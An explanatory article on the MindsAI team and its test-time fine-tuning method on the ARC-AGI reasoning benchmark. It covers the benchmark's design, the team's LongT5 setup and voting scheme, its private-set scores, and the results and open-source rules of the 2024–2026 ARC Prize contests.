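# MindsAI and test-time fine-tuning on ARC-AGI

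## What is ARC-AGI, and who are MindsAI?

ARC-AGI is a series of tests of abstract reasoning for computers. In each puzzle, the solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). He and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop added "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, to the name when they launched the annual ARC Prize competition in June 2024. The 2019 puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder puzzles of the same kind, and ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 with interactive games.

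MindsAI is a small research team led by Jack Cole, with Mohamed Osman and, in 2024, Michael Hodel. It was the first team to get competitive scores on ARC-AGI with neural networks, when programs that searched through hand-written operations held the records. Its main technique is test-time fine-tuning (TTFT), in which the network trains further on each puzzle before answering it. The team used TTFT to reach 55.5%, the highest score in the 2024 competition. *PotARCin* (2026) notes that large reasoning models have since come close to saturating ARC-AGI-1. A score in the thirties, which was a record in 2023, therefore looks low now.

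### What a task looks like

Each ARC puzzle is called a task. It has a few demonstration pairs, each an input grid with its correct output grid, and one or more test inputs whose outputs the solver must produce. A grid is a rectangle of cells, from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30, and each cell has one of ten colours. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, counted an average of 3.3 demonstration pairs per task, and the typical grid is about nine cells by ten.

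*Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) includes an easy task with three demonstration pairs. The input grids contain single coloured cells. In the outputs, every red cell gains four yellow cells at its corners and every blue cell gains four orange cells at its sides, while cyan and magenta cells are unchanged. Without being told the rules, the solver has to work out that a cell's colour determines what happens to it, that red and blue follow different rules, and that some colours don't change. It then has to produce the whole output for a new input, choosing the grid's height and width as well as its contents.

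An answer earns credit only if it matches the correct grid exactly, so a single wrong cell means no credit. Guessing is hopeless, since a 30-by-30 grid alone allows 10^900 answers. Chollet's original rules allowed three attempts at each test input, while ARC Prize allows two.

People find most ARC-AGI tasks easy. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) puts the average human time for an ARC-AGI-1 task at about 30 seconds. Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024) cites a New York University study of forty tasks from the training set, in which, on average, about 84% of online workers solved each task. Mitchell adds that this figure is probably too high for the harder tasks used in competitions.

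### What Chollet wanted to measure

Chollet built ARC-AGI around a definition of intelligence. AI researchers had mostly compared machines with people by their skill at particular activities, such as board games. He objected that developers can "buy" that kind of skill, because enough built-in knowledge or training data will make a system good at almost any one activity without making it any better at handling the next. So he defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over some range of tasks, relative to its priors, its experience and the generalization difficulty of the tasks. Priors are what the system knows before it starts, and experience is the practice it then gets. Generalization difficulty is roughly how far the test departs from the practice, and it is zero when the simplest program that fits the practice examples also handles the test. If two systems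 have the same priors and the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

He also gave the definition a mathematical form, using algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Without its weighting terms, the formula comes down to a ratio:

generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The formula averages this over the tasks on which the system reaches a set level of skill, and over the possible courses of training that could get it there. A system scores high if it generalizes widely from little prior knowledge and training.

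An ARC score is the percentage of tasks solved, which is a much cruder measure than that. Chollet listed the lack of any measure of generalization difficulty among the test's weaknesses. He tried to hold priors and experience constant so that a plain percentage could stand in for efficiency. Within one task, the experience is the few demonstration pairs, which are the same for every solver. For priors, he restricted the tasks to what developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, the assumptions that people seem to be born with: that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, and the beginnings of counting and geometry. No task needs language or a learned symbol such as an arrow.

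This is also why Chollet kept some tasks hidden and made them all different. A developer who had seen the test could solve it herself and write the answers into her program, and the score would then measure her intelligence. He therefore wanted tasks that were new to the developers as well as to their systems. Since no two tasks are the same, a system gains little by memorizing old ones. He also avoided generating the tasks with a single program, because a competitor might reverse-engineer it, and he looked for tasks that would make extra practice data hard to produce. But Hodel later wrote RE-ARC, a set of programs that generate unlimited new examples of the published training tasks.

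ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 tasks. The training set has 400 of the easier ones, and the public evaluation set has 400 harder ones that developers can use to test or train their systems. Chollet held back the other 200. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers' technical report on that year's contest, describes these as a private evaluation set of 100 tasks, on which competition entries run without internet access, and a semi-private set of 100 for testing commercial models hosted on other companies' servers. Nearly every important score in the history of MindsAI comes from the 100 private tasks, where each task is worth one percentage point.

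Chollet wrote that, with only a thousand tasks, the collection might contain enough overlap to allow an unintelligent shortcut. He planned public competitions partly because they should reveal any such shortcut quickly.

### Programs and predictions

He expected a solution to come from program synthesis, also known as induction, in which the solver searches for a program that turns every demonstration input into its output, then runs that program on the test input. He suggested starting with a domain-specific language, a small programming language whose basic commands cover the kinds of things that happen in ARC grids, and having a computer combine those commands into candidate programs. As far as he knew in 2019, no existing machine-learning method, including deep learning, could make real progress on the test.

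The first competition supported his view. The data-science platform Kaggle hosted it in 2020, with $20,000 in prizes and 913 teams. The winner, Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed as "icecuber", solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force program search. Guillermo Barbadillo's notes, *State of the art*, which he compiled while preparing an entry for the 2024 contest, include Wind's description of the program. Wind wrote 42 functions that each transform a grid, or 142 counting variants, and had the computer try chains of up to four of them, about 400 million possible chains. The search stayed manageable because different chains often produce the same grid, and the program needed to keep only one of them. A further step stacked partial results. Wind had first coded solutions to 100 of the public evaluation tasks by hand to decide which functions to include.

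As a late addition, Wind ran the search again on copies of each task flipped along the diagonals, which raised the number of hidden tasks solved from 17 to 21. By his account, this helped more than all the work of making the search go one step deeper. MindsAI would later benefit considerably from a similar idea. Wind wrote that he did not feel his solution "brings us closer to AGI".

Neural networks did far worse. According to *ARC Prize 2024*, no deep-learning entry in the 2020 contest scored above 1%, and GPT-3, a large language model OpenAI released that year, scored 0% on the public evaluation set when researchers prompted it directly with the tasks as text. Larger models did only slightly better. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 5% on its own on the semi-private set, according to the results ARC Prize (2024) published at the end of its first contest.

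The other approach is transduction, in which the solver predicts the output grid directly without writing down a rule. Its drawback is that the solver can't test a predicted grid against the demonstration pairs, as it can a program, and discard it if it fails. Cole and Osman concede this but still prefer transduction. A program has to spell out every detail, run without errors and work on every input in the task, and they point out that a person would usually fill in the grid faster than they could write and debug code for it. They also doubt that search can work in general, because even a few basic concepts allow a near-infinite number of transformations. They see ARC tasks as closer to perception than to calculation, and think neural networks are good at perception. In their first trials, a network that wrote code did worse than one that wrote the grid.

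Mitchell pieced the method together from interviews before the team had published anything, and thought it worked by writing programs. Cole and Osman say the answer itself comes from transduction, although in training they also had the network name the functions behind some of the artificial puzzles.

### Cole, Osman and Hodel

None of the three worked at a large AI company. In his profile on the forum of Numenta, a brain-research company, Cole says he is a clinical psychologist in private practice who also runs an app development and consulting business. He writes there that the study of the human mind and of artificial intelligence can inform each other. Osman was still looking for a place to do a doctorate in machine learning in June 2024. Hodel was already well known among ARC enthusiasts for his tools, including RE-ARC and a domain-specific language for the training tasks.

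Cole and Osman were collaborating by 2023, when the ARC Prize organisers first saw them use test-time training, another name for TTFT. Hodel had joined by June 2024, and Cole and Osman credit him with a significant impact on that year's results. All three had taken part in the ARCathons, competitions that the Swiss laboratory Lab42 ran in 2022 and 2023. How they met is unclear, but the small community around those contests seems the most likely place.

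The team's members had other occupations when they produced their early results. The team later became part of Tufa Labs, which Benjamin Crouzier founded in Zurich to work on reasoning models. The organisers mentioned Tufa Labs as a funded startup in their December 2024 report. Cole and Osman signed their 2025 paper as members of Tufa Labs and described MindsAI as the company's core research team.

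### The record up to June 2024

For about three years after Wind's win, the best scores came from putting existing programs together. Mitchell gives 31% for a combination of the two best entries of 2020. ARCathon 2022 drew 118 teams and did little to change the picture. Its winner solved only 6% of the tasks, according to *The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC)*, well below what Wind had managed two years earlier. Davoser Zeitung's *Lab42* (2023) identifies that winner only as a student at ETH Zurich, and reports that Lab42 and the student then pushed the record above 30%, again by combining older solutions. (The newspaper puts the best combination from 2020 at 29%, slightly under Mitchell's figure.)

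MindsAI broke this pattern in 2023. Cole and Osman write that an early version of their method took first place in that year's ARCathon, though they do not give its score or say whether they shared the place. Mitchell dates the team's score of 34% on the private evaluation set to the same year. On a test of a hundred tasks, that was only three more than the 31% combination from 2020. The result was new because it came from a neural network, and the best neural networks had scored near zero in 2020.

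Published accounts disagree slightly about the figure. The organisers' 2024 report gives the best score before that year's contest as 33% in its text and 34.3% in its chart. The existence of two scoreboards probably explains most of the difference. Lab42's credited the team with 34 of the 100 hidden tasks, while a comment by Chollet that Barbadillo preserves gives 33% as the best score on Kaggle in June 2024. The decimal in 34.3% is odd because a count of solved tasks out of 100 would give a whole percentage. It could come from counting test inputs instead of tasks, since a few tasks have more than one.

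Scores differ much more between the private and public tasks, so a score on one set is a poor guide to a score on the other. In the same comment, Chollet wrote that the best single system, also from MindsAI, scored 54% on the public evaluation set, and that entries generally lost 10 to 20 points when they moved to the private set. He suspected that information about the published tasks leaks into a system through its training data or a developer's adjustments. He also thought the public set probably contains more easy tasks, since nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty.

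ARC Prize opened that month with more than $1 million in prizes. Within eleven days Cole, Osman and Hodel had raised the record on the private evaluation set to 39%, as ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 1* (2024) announced.

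## How does test-time fine-tuning work, and how much does it add?

Developers usually train a neural network by adjusting its weights, the numbers its behaviour depends on, and then freeze them before putting the network to use. Test-time fine-tuning (TTFT) continues the training during the test, on practice tasks that the system makes from each task's demonstration pairs. Cole and Osman described the method in June 2025, about two years after they began using it. In their tests on the private evaluation set, a network solved 13 tasks with fixed weights and 39 with TTFT.

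The general idea is older. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for image classifiers that had to handle pictures unlike their training data, such as blurred or noisy ones. Because a test image has no label, the method rotated the image by a multiple of 90 degrees and trained the network to predict the angle. After ten small weight updates on copies of the image, the network classified it. This training helps only indirectly, by tuning the layers that angle prediction and classification share. An ARC task offers much better training material because its demonstration pairs are worked examples of the same rule that the test input requires.

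### The network

Cole and Osman started from LongT5, a Google language model that turns one text into another. Its encoder processes the input text, and its decoder writes the output one symbol at a time. The team converted each task into a single line of text. Each colour becomes a digit, spaces separate the rows of a grid, and words such as "train", "input" and "output" label the grids. A two-by-two black grid with a red cell in the top left corner becomes "20 00".

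These texts can get long. Three demonstration pairs and a test input make seven grids, which at the maximum size contain 6,300 cells. In the original T5 every symbol interacts with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the length. According to *LongT5* (2021), the newer model reduces this cost with a sparser pattern, in which a symbol interacts mainly with its neighbours. (*ARC Prize 2024* describes the network in that year's entry as a Salesforce T5 model, so the team may have used more than one member of the T5 family.)

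The choice of an encoder had to do with attention, the step in which a network updates its representation of each symbol using other symbols. Most chatbots use masked attention, in which a symbol can draw only on the symbols before it. In the text of an ARC task, each input grid comes before its output grid, so a masked network can't use the output when it represents the input. LongT5's encoder has no mask, and Cole and Osman found that it did substantially better than masked networks of similar size. They think the missing mask is probably the main reason, but they couldn't run the experiments needed to separate its effect from that of other differences between the designs.

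They also wanted the network to process all the pairs together. Their example is a task that mirrors red objects horizontally and blue objects vertically. A system that encodes each pair separately and then averages the results can lose track of which colour goes with which direction.

The decoder writes the output grid directly, which Cole and Osman consider easier than writing a program to produce it. They compared the two approaches in trials but give no scores. They cite *CodeIt* (2024), in which a language model learned to write programs in Hodel's domain-specific language and solved 14.8% of the public evaluation tasks. They attribute that score partly to the model's handling each pair in isolation.

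### Training before the test

Before the network attempted any hidden task, the team trained it on a broad mixture of data. This included language tasks, such as answering questions about a passage, following instructions and solving mathematics problems, and programming tasks, including a set of 110,000 exercises. Cole and Osman observed that code improved ARC performance more than language did. They attribute this to the fact that continuing a half-finished program requires keeping track of every variable defined earlier, while a reader can often follow a paragraph from the middle.

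The rest consisted of puzzles. The team generated grids with damaged symmetries to repair, grids that evolve step by step under simple rules, and text puzzles built from 100 string operations. For some grid puzzles, a computer picked functions at random from a language based on the one Wind wrote for the 2020 contest. Training the network both to name those functions and to produce the output grid worked better than training it on either task alone.

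The team deliberately gave these puzzles more evidence than a solver should need. If the examples fit more than one rule, the network can't infer the answer from them, and training instead stores a default guess in the weights. That guess may then interfere on a task whose examples support a different answer.

The mixture also included altered copies of the published ARC tasks, and *ARC Prize 2024* says that the 2024 model was trained on the public evaluation set. Scores on the public tasks are therefore of little use for judging this network, and the results that matter are those from the private set.

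In early 2024 the team added data from RE-ARC, which Hodel built on his earlier domain-specific language (*Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation*, 2024). The language has 160 functions, according to *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026). Some find objects or count colours, others rotate, mirror or fill parts of a grid, and a few combine other functions into larger ones. Hodel released the language with 400 handwritten programs, one for each training task. Unlike Wind, he designed his language from the training tasks alone, as *CodeIt* points out.

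For each of the 400 training tasks, RE-ARC has a generator, which makes new pairs, and a verifier, which checks them. One of these tasks is the easy one in which red cells gain yellow corners and blue cells gain orange sides. A generator for it might work like this:

1. Choose a height and width at random.
2. Scatter red, blue and other coloured cells over the grid, trying a new position whenever two of them would be too close together. This is the input.
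3. Copy the grid and add the yellow and orange cells. This is the output.
4. Pass the input to the verifier, a separate program that applies the rule, and keep the pair only if the verifier's output matches.

The generator can also make harder or easier examples by taking a lower and an upper bound between 0 and 1 and using them to limit every quantity it draws at random. If a grid could have any height from 1 to 30, bounds of 1/3 and 1 restrict it to heights from 10 to 30. If it could have two to five objects, bounds of 0 and 1/2 give two or three. Hodel reports that every generator can produce at least 10,000 different examples, and that the median task yields about 1,000 checked examples per second.

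Hodel made RE-ARC's examples much more varied than the originals. If all the pairs in a task have the same grid size but the rule doesn't depend on it, the generator varies the size. This makes it harder for a network to rely on accidental features of the original pairs, but it requires judging what the rule is. Hodel aimed for examples that most people who had seen only the original pairs could solve within three guesses, but he says he can't guarantee this. *ARC-GEN* (2025) illustrates the problem with a comparison in which many solution programs from another collection, BARC, fail on RE-ARC's examples because these vary so widely.

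RE-ARC generates more examples of 400 known rules but adds no new rules. Hodel, its creator, distinguishes generalizing within a task from generalizing across tasks, and calls the latter much more relevant. The private set tests generalization across tasks. Cole and Osman say RE-ARC improved their results anyway, but don't say by how much.

### Fine-tuning on one task

Suppose that a hidden task has three demonstration pairs, A, B and C, and one test input. The system sets C aside and builds a smaller task, with A and B as its demonstration pairs and C's input as its test input. It already has C's correct output, so it can check the network's answer. Holding out A and then B in the same way brings the total to three practice tasks. With K pairs, written (x₁, y₁) to (x_K, y_K), practice task number j is:

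demonstration pairs (xₖ, yₖ) for every k ≠ j; test input xⱼ; correct output yⱼ

A network could soon memorize three practice tasks, so the system makes altered copies. Each grid has eight orientations (four rotations, including the original, and a mirror image of each), which makes 3 × 8 = 24 practice tasks. The two remaining demonstration pairs can appear in either order, which doubles the total to 48. Shuffling the ten colours gives 10!, or about 3.6 million, possible recolourings of each.

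Every grid within a practice task gets the same alteration, so the task still has a consistent rule. Objects that dropped to the bottom of the grid might now slide to the left, and red cells with yellow corners might become green cells with grey corners. However, some practice tasks will not provide enough information to solve them. If blue cells appear only in pair C, pairs A and B do not show what should happen to them. The team avoided such gaps in its pre-training puzzles, but holding out pairs will sometimes create them.

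For each practice task, the network assigns probabilities to the possible symbols at each position of the output. The loss, which measures the error, is larger when the correct symbols get less probability. An optimizer then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. After a brief round of these updates, the network receives the real task, with all three pairs and the test input. *ARC Prize 2024* describes the result as a different variant of the original network for each task.

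Updating all the weights takes a lot of compute, so a common alternative is to freeze them and train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. Cole and Osman preferred full updates because they were simple and certain to be powerful enough for the new abstractions in ARC, but they say lighter methods may also work. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, got a large gain by training a separate adapter for each task. The form of the practice tasks also mattered. Their system solved 38% fewer tasks when they trained on single pairs, without the other pairs as context, and 55% fewer when they left out rotations and other transformations.

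### Beam search and voting

The decoder writes a grid one symbol at a time, and each choice affects the next. Always taking the most probable symbol is risky because the decoder can't go back and correct a mistake. Beam search keeps several partial grids and ranks them by the probability of the whole sequence so far. For example, the first cell might be red with probability 0.6 and blue with 0.4. If the best continuation after red has probability 0.5 and the best after blue has 0.9, the two sequences have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.36. Beam search would then rank the blue sequence higher, while a decoder that took the best symbol each time would already have chosen red.

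AIRV adds a vote. The system rotates or mirrors the whole task, has the network solve each altered copy, and turns the predicted grids back to the original orientation. It then counts how often each grid appears. With eight copies, the result might be:

| Predicted grid, after reversal | Votes |
|---|---|
| P | 3 |
| Q | 2 |
| R, S and T | 1 each |

The contest allows two attempts, so the system submits P and Q. If P is correct, the task counts as solved even though the network got it wrong on five copies out of eight. Cole and Osman explain that correct predictions tend to agree more often than mistakes do, because an answer can be wrong in many ways. Beam search on a single copy can't provide this vote, because its candidates all differ from one another. The approach assumes a reasonably competent network, since the wrong grid will win if the network gets the rule wrong in the same way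 in every orientation.

### Scores on the private tasks

Cole and Osman tested three sizes of LongT5 on the 100 private tasks. They had enough computing power to train only the base model, the middle size, on all their data, so they trained the small and large models on about 10% of the data. Each run had two hours on one P100, a graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, or an average of 72 seconds per task for fine-tuning and prediction together. The 2024 contest allowed 12 hours.

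| LongT5 model | Neither method | AIRV only | TTFT and AIRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, fully trained | 5 | 13 | 39 |
| Small, partly trained | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Large, partly trained | 10 | 18 | 26 |

The base model solved 5 tasks on its own, 13 with AIRV, and 39 with both AIRV and TTFT. The paper describes these gains as boosts of "260%" from AIRV and a further "300%" from TTFT, but those figures are ratios of the new score to the old one. The actual increases are 160% and 200%. A later version, with more optimization and more ARC training, produced the team's scores of 55.5% and 58%.

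A gain of 26 tasks out of 100 is too large to attribute to chance. The smaller differences in the table are less certain, because the choice of tasks alone gives a score of 39 out of 100 a standard error of about five points. Without TTFT, the large model beat the base model by five points both times, which could easily be chance. With TTFT, the base model led by 13 points, but even that is only about two standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent.

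With AIRV alone and no fine-tuning during the test, the base and large models scored 13 and 18. These scores seem to contradict the claim in *ARC Prize 2024* that no transduction system with fixed weights had scored above 11%. The organisers may not have known of these runs, or may have meant only systems that make a single prediction without voting.

The separate effects of model size and pre-training length are harder to determine. Cole and Osman conclude that size matters more than long pre-training when the weights stay fixed, but less once TTFT is used. However, they fully trained only the base model, which is the middle of the three sizes. A fully trained large model or a partly trained base model would have separated the two factors. The two-hour limit also complicates the comparison, because a larger model gets through fewer updates in that time. They doubt that speed explains the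 pattern, since the small model is the fastest of the three but gained less from TTFT than the base model.

They also never ran TTFT without AIRV, so the threefold gain is what TTFT adds to a system that already votes. Its effect on a single prediction could be larger or smaller. The AIRV runs also used beam search, which may account for part of the rise from 5 to 13. Akyürek and colleagues tested voting separately and found that pooling predictions from several transformations improved results markedly over using any one transformation.

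Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) provide the best evidence on the effect of pre-training, in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*. They scored two much smaller networks, VARC and TRM, on the 400 public evaluation tasks, using every combination of five amounts of pre-training and four of test-time training. They trained both networks from scratch on the ARC training tasks alone, so earlier exposure to the test tasks was not a concern. Using about twenty times as many practice examples at test time took at least ten times as much computing and improved the score in every comparison, with a median gain of 6.1 points for VARC and 5.4 for TRM.

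Pre-training had less consistent effects. It raised TRM's best score from 19.6% to 37.5%, but VARC's only from 35.5% to 40%. Adding more pre-training to an already high amount always helped TRM, but helped VARC only half the time. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck ran each combination once, so small differences mean little. Still, the results support training at test time for quite different networks. The need for long pre-training seems to depend on the network, so what Cole and Osman saw in LongT5 may not hold for others.

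### Why might it work?

One of Cole and Osman's three explanations is that TTFT lets the network start again with a different reading of the task. They describe a task in which the answer is the colour of the one line that doesn't cross any other. A solver might first treat the answer as the colour of the thinnest line, because that fits the first few examples. It would then process the grids in terms of thickness and could miss the crossings. Fine-tuning on held-out pairs exposes the mistake, and the updated network processes every grid again. This explanation motivates the method and fits the results, but they report no experiment that tracked a network as it moved from a wrong reading to a right one.

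The second explanation is that TTFT makes the network more precise. A network may find the right rule and still get a cell or two wrong. The paper suggests that these errors are likely due to the network's limited depth, and that practice on the task at hand helps it apply the rule more accurately. If so, many of the newly solved tasks should have been near misses before TTFT. Counting near misses before and after would test this directly.

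The third concerns the long pre-training, and Cole and Osman present it as a hypothesis. They argue that pre-training teaches the network general habits as well as Core Knowledge: to expect grids in pairs, to prefer simple rules, and to check a possible rule against all the examples. Citing other researchers' work on how features form in networks, they suggest that with enough training the early layers come to encode these habits, which would leave the later layers free to learn what a new task requires during the brief fine-tuning. The base model's large gain is consistent with this, but they did not examine what the different layers of their own network had learned, and the gain could also reflect a favourable balance between size and speed under the two-hour limit.

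## Why did the best score of 2024 win no prize, and what followed?

MindsAI finished ARC Prize 2024 with the highest score, 55.5%, but won no prize because it did not publish its code. The ARChitects, who published their code, won first prize with 53.5%. A year later MindsAI released its code and came third in the first contest on ARC-AGI-2. Tufa Labs, the company it had joined, won the ARC-AGI-3 contest in 2026, but neither Cole nor Osman is among that project's known members.

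### The 2024 contest and the open-source rule

The contest ran on Kaggle from 11 June to 10 November 2024. According to *ARC Prize 2024*, each entry had 12 hours, or about seven minutes per task, to work through the 100 private tasks on a machine with one P100 graphics processor and no internet access. Without internet access, entries could not use commercial models such as GPT-4o. The organisers offered a grand prize of $600,000 for reaching 85%, and smaller prizes for the best scores and papers.

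MindsAI raised its June record of 39% to 41% in mid-July, the first score above 40%, as ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 3* announced. At that point only six teams had beaten the open-source templates that anyone could copy. By November 1,430 teams had entered, and ARC Prize (2024) published these final scores on the private evaluation set:

| Team | Score | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | 55.5% | none |
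| the ARChitects | 53.5% | $25,000 |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 40% | $10,000 |
| alijs | 40% | $5,000 |
| William Wu | 37% | $5,000 |
| PoohAI | 37% | $5,000 |

A two-point lead on a test of 100 tasks is too small to show that MindsAI had a better system than the ARChitects. Both teams scored well ahead of everyone else, and nobody came near 85%.

Entrants had until 24 November, two weeks after the contest closed, to publish their code, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Code Submissions Closed* (2024). Kaggle had scored entries on the private tasks throughout the contest, so MindsAI could see its standing before deciding whether to publish. Publishing would have earned MindsAI $25,000 and given every rival the leading system to build on.

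In their 2025 paper, Cole and Osman do not explain the decision not to open-source, and no public statement of the team's reasons is known. The organisers blamed the incentives. They knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had changed their plans to work on ARC-AGI. They called their reward for open-sourcing "not quite compatible" with such teams, and gave MindsAI as the example. *ARC Prize 2024* adds that small prizes do not motivate startups that already have funding.

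Tufa Labs' circumstances fit that explanation. In a December job advertisement, Tufa Labs (2024) announced that it had recently acquired the MindsAI team. It planned to solve ARC first and then use the result to raise more money. It was also hiring people to improve the MindsAI system at $100,000 to $135,000 a year, so first prize would have covered one salary for two or three months. Tufa Labs therefore had an obvious commercial reason to keep the code private. The advertisement does not mention publication, so this remains an inference.

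### The 58% figure and the Salesforce model

Cole and Osman report the team's best 2024 score as 58%, while the organisers give 55.5% in both their results and their technical report. For the higher figure, Cole and Osman cite only the ARC Prize website. They attribute it to the "final version" of their approach, so it most likely came from a later run on the same private tasks. They don't give the run's date or say how much computing it used. The 2.5-point difference could be due to chance.

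The Salesforce T5 model that *ARC Prize 2024* describes was probably CodeT5, which Salesforce trained on program code. Cole and Osman attribute the top score to a later version of their approach without naming the network, so the team may have switched from LongT5. If it did, the LongT5 experiments show how much TTFT can add, but they used a different system from the one that scored 55.5%.

### How the idea spread without the code

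MindsAI withheld its code but discussed its method publicly. Cole and Osman posted a description of their techniques on Lab42's website in 2023. In June 2024 all three members discussed their work on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*, and the organisers' July newsletter recommended the interview to anyone who wanted to learn about the leading approach. By the end of the year, the three largest prizes the organisers paid, worth $50,000, $25,000 and $20,000, had all gone to work that used test-time training.

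Akyürek, Damani and colleagues at MIT won the $20,000 paper prize. The first version of their study, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), started from Meta's Llama 3 language models. These use masked attention, so the method does not depend on the unmasked encoder that Cole and Osman favoured. For each test task, the system generated up to 250 practice tasks and trained on them twice, in batches of two, for about 250 updates.

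Their system also used a different voting method, with two rounds. It solved several transformed copies of the task, with the demonstration pairs in different orders, and kept the three most frequent grids for each transformation. A second vote among those grids chose the two answers to submit. This did better than a single vote over all the predictions, and came close to the score it would have got by always choosing the correct grid when it was among the candidates.

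The paper's headline gain of "up to 6×" comes from a development set of 80 public evaluation tasks, where test-time training raised the number solved from 5 to 29. Giving each task its own adapter mattered, because one adapter shared across all the tasks solved seven fewer. On all 400 public evaluation tasks, the 8-billion-weight model rose from 18.3% to 47.1%, a factor of about 2.6. (The text gives the starting point as 39.3%, but the paper's results table lists that as the score of a different team's model.)

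That other model came from BARC, a project led by researchers at Cornell. Akyürek and colleagues also achieved the paper's best purely neural score, 53%, by applying their method to the BARC network, which had scored 39.3% with its own form of test-time training. Their changes therefore added about 14 points. They warn that Llama's original training data may have included the public tasks, although the model did very poorly on them without further training.

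A joint MIT and Cornell entry is better evidence of how the method did on hidden tasks. It scored 62.8% on the public evaluation set and 47.5% on the semi-private set, where ARC Prize allowed entrants up to about a thousand times the Kaggle computing budget. ARC Prize reports that the entry improved after training on 400,000 artificial tasks from Cornell. The MIT system was too slow for the main contest because it needed about 12 hours for 100 tasks, even on an A100, a much faster processor than the P100. On far weaker hardware, MindsAI scored eight points higher than the joint entry's 47.5%, though on a different set of hidden tasks.

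The ARChitects, whose members include Daniel Franzen and Jan Disselhoff, got a large language model to run within Kaggle's limits. They also fine-tuned it on the hidden tasks' demonstration pairs. To choose an answer, they had the network rate each candidate grid's probability again under several rotations and recolourings of the task, whereas AIRV counts votes. A grid that the network had written for only one orientation could therefore win if it also looked probable in the others. The team called its paper *The LLM ARChitect: Solving ARC-AGI Is a Matter of Perspective*.

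### Who learned what from MindsAI?

The MIT group and MindsAI describe the connection between their work differently. Akyürek and colleagues mention MindsAI in one sentence, citing the podcast and crediting the team with "promising results" from test-time training on ARC. They trace the general method to Sun and colleagues' work on images, and present their practice tasks and voting as new. Cole and Osman call the MIT study a replication based on their own approach. They say the test-time training in BARC also derives from their 2023 post and the podcast.

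The citation shows that the MIT group knew of MindsAI's success before publishing, but not that they copied the details. Several of those details had other sources. Holding out one example at a time is an old statistical technique, Wind had run his program on flipped tasks in 2020, and the MIT paper cites earlier researchers who rotated ARC tasks to get more candidate answers. Two groups starting from the same techniques could easily have combined them in similar ways.

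MindsAI's influence on the ARChitects is harder to establish. The two teams competed against each other in 2024, when the interview was already public. Some influence is likely, but its extent can't be determined from the order of events.

The strongest evidence of influence is the MIT group's use of RE-ARC, which Hodel had published. The group trained its networks on RE-ARC's examples before the test. It also tried adding artificial tasks from generators written by GPT-4 models, but these lowered the score by 5% after test-time training, so the group left them out of the final system.

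### Third place in 2025, with open code

For ARC Prize 2025, the organisers began requiring teams to share their solutions before seeing their final scores, according to ARC Prize. A team could therefore no longer learn that it had won and then choose whether to publish. Scores on the semi-private set determined the standings during the contest, and scores on a separate private set determined the winners.

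The 2025 contest ran from 26 March to 3 November on the harder tasks of ARC-AGI-2 and drew 1,455 teams, about as many as the year before (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). MindsAI competed as "MindsAI @ Tufa Labs", published its code and a paper, and took third place with 12.64%. NVARC came first with 24.03% and the ARChitects second with 16.53% (ARC Prize, 2025).

Some accounts give MindsAI's score as 15.42%, but the ARC Prize standings during the contest show that this was its score on the semi-private set. Each set has 120 tasks, so the drop to 12.64% is a difference of about three tasks and could be chance. A company called Giotto.ai led those standings with 27.08% but does not appear among the winners, possibly because of the open-source rule.

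MindsAI's system still relied on TTFT and on combining answers from altered copies of each task. ARC Prize also lists new pre-training techniques and tokenizer dropout. A language model's tokenizer cuts text into chunks, usually keeping a common string as one chunk. It might always cut the row "0020" into "00" and "20". Dropout randomly skips some of the joins that form these chunks, so the same row might reach the network as "0", "02" and "0", or as four separate digits.

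Tokenizer dropout changes how the system splits a row into tokens but leaves the grid unchanged, so it can vary a task in addition to rotating and recolouring it. A network trained on several versions is less likely to depend on one way of splitting a row, and different versions can yield different predictions for the vote. ARC Prize does not separate the effect of this technique from that of the others. LongT5, the network in Cole and Osman's paper, reappeared in March 2026 in another ARC system related to their design.

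NVARC consisted of Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget, two researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia describes their network as a fine-tuned model with 4 billion weights, and its answers cost about $0.20 per task. The organisers called the main part of their system "Architects-style". Like the previous year's winner, it was a network that trained at test time, and it had also been trained on a large supply of artificial tasks. The ARChitects had since switched to a network that fills in a whole grid over several rounds and can revise its earlier guesses.

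The 2025 winners built on the version of test-time training whose code was public. MindsAI's system had scored slightly higher in 2024, but other teams could not run or modify it.

### Tufa Labs in 2026

The 2026 competition had one contest on ARC-AGI-2 and another on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system plays unfamiliar games without being told the rules or the goal. ARC Prize again required teams to publish their solutions before receiving official private scores. Because this was the last Kaggle contest on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize promised the contest's grand prize to the top-scoring team, according to its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*.

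The results came out on 4 December. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2's private set. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, led with 91.25%, almost four times the winning score of 2025. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI grand prize. Tufa Labs came second, so its score was between 85% and 91.25%.

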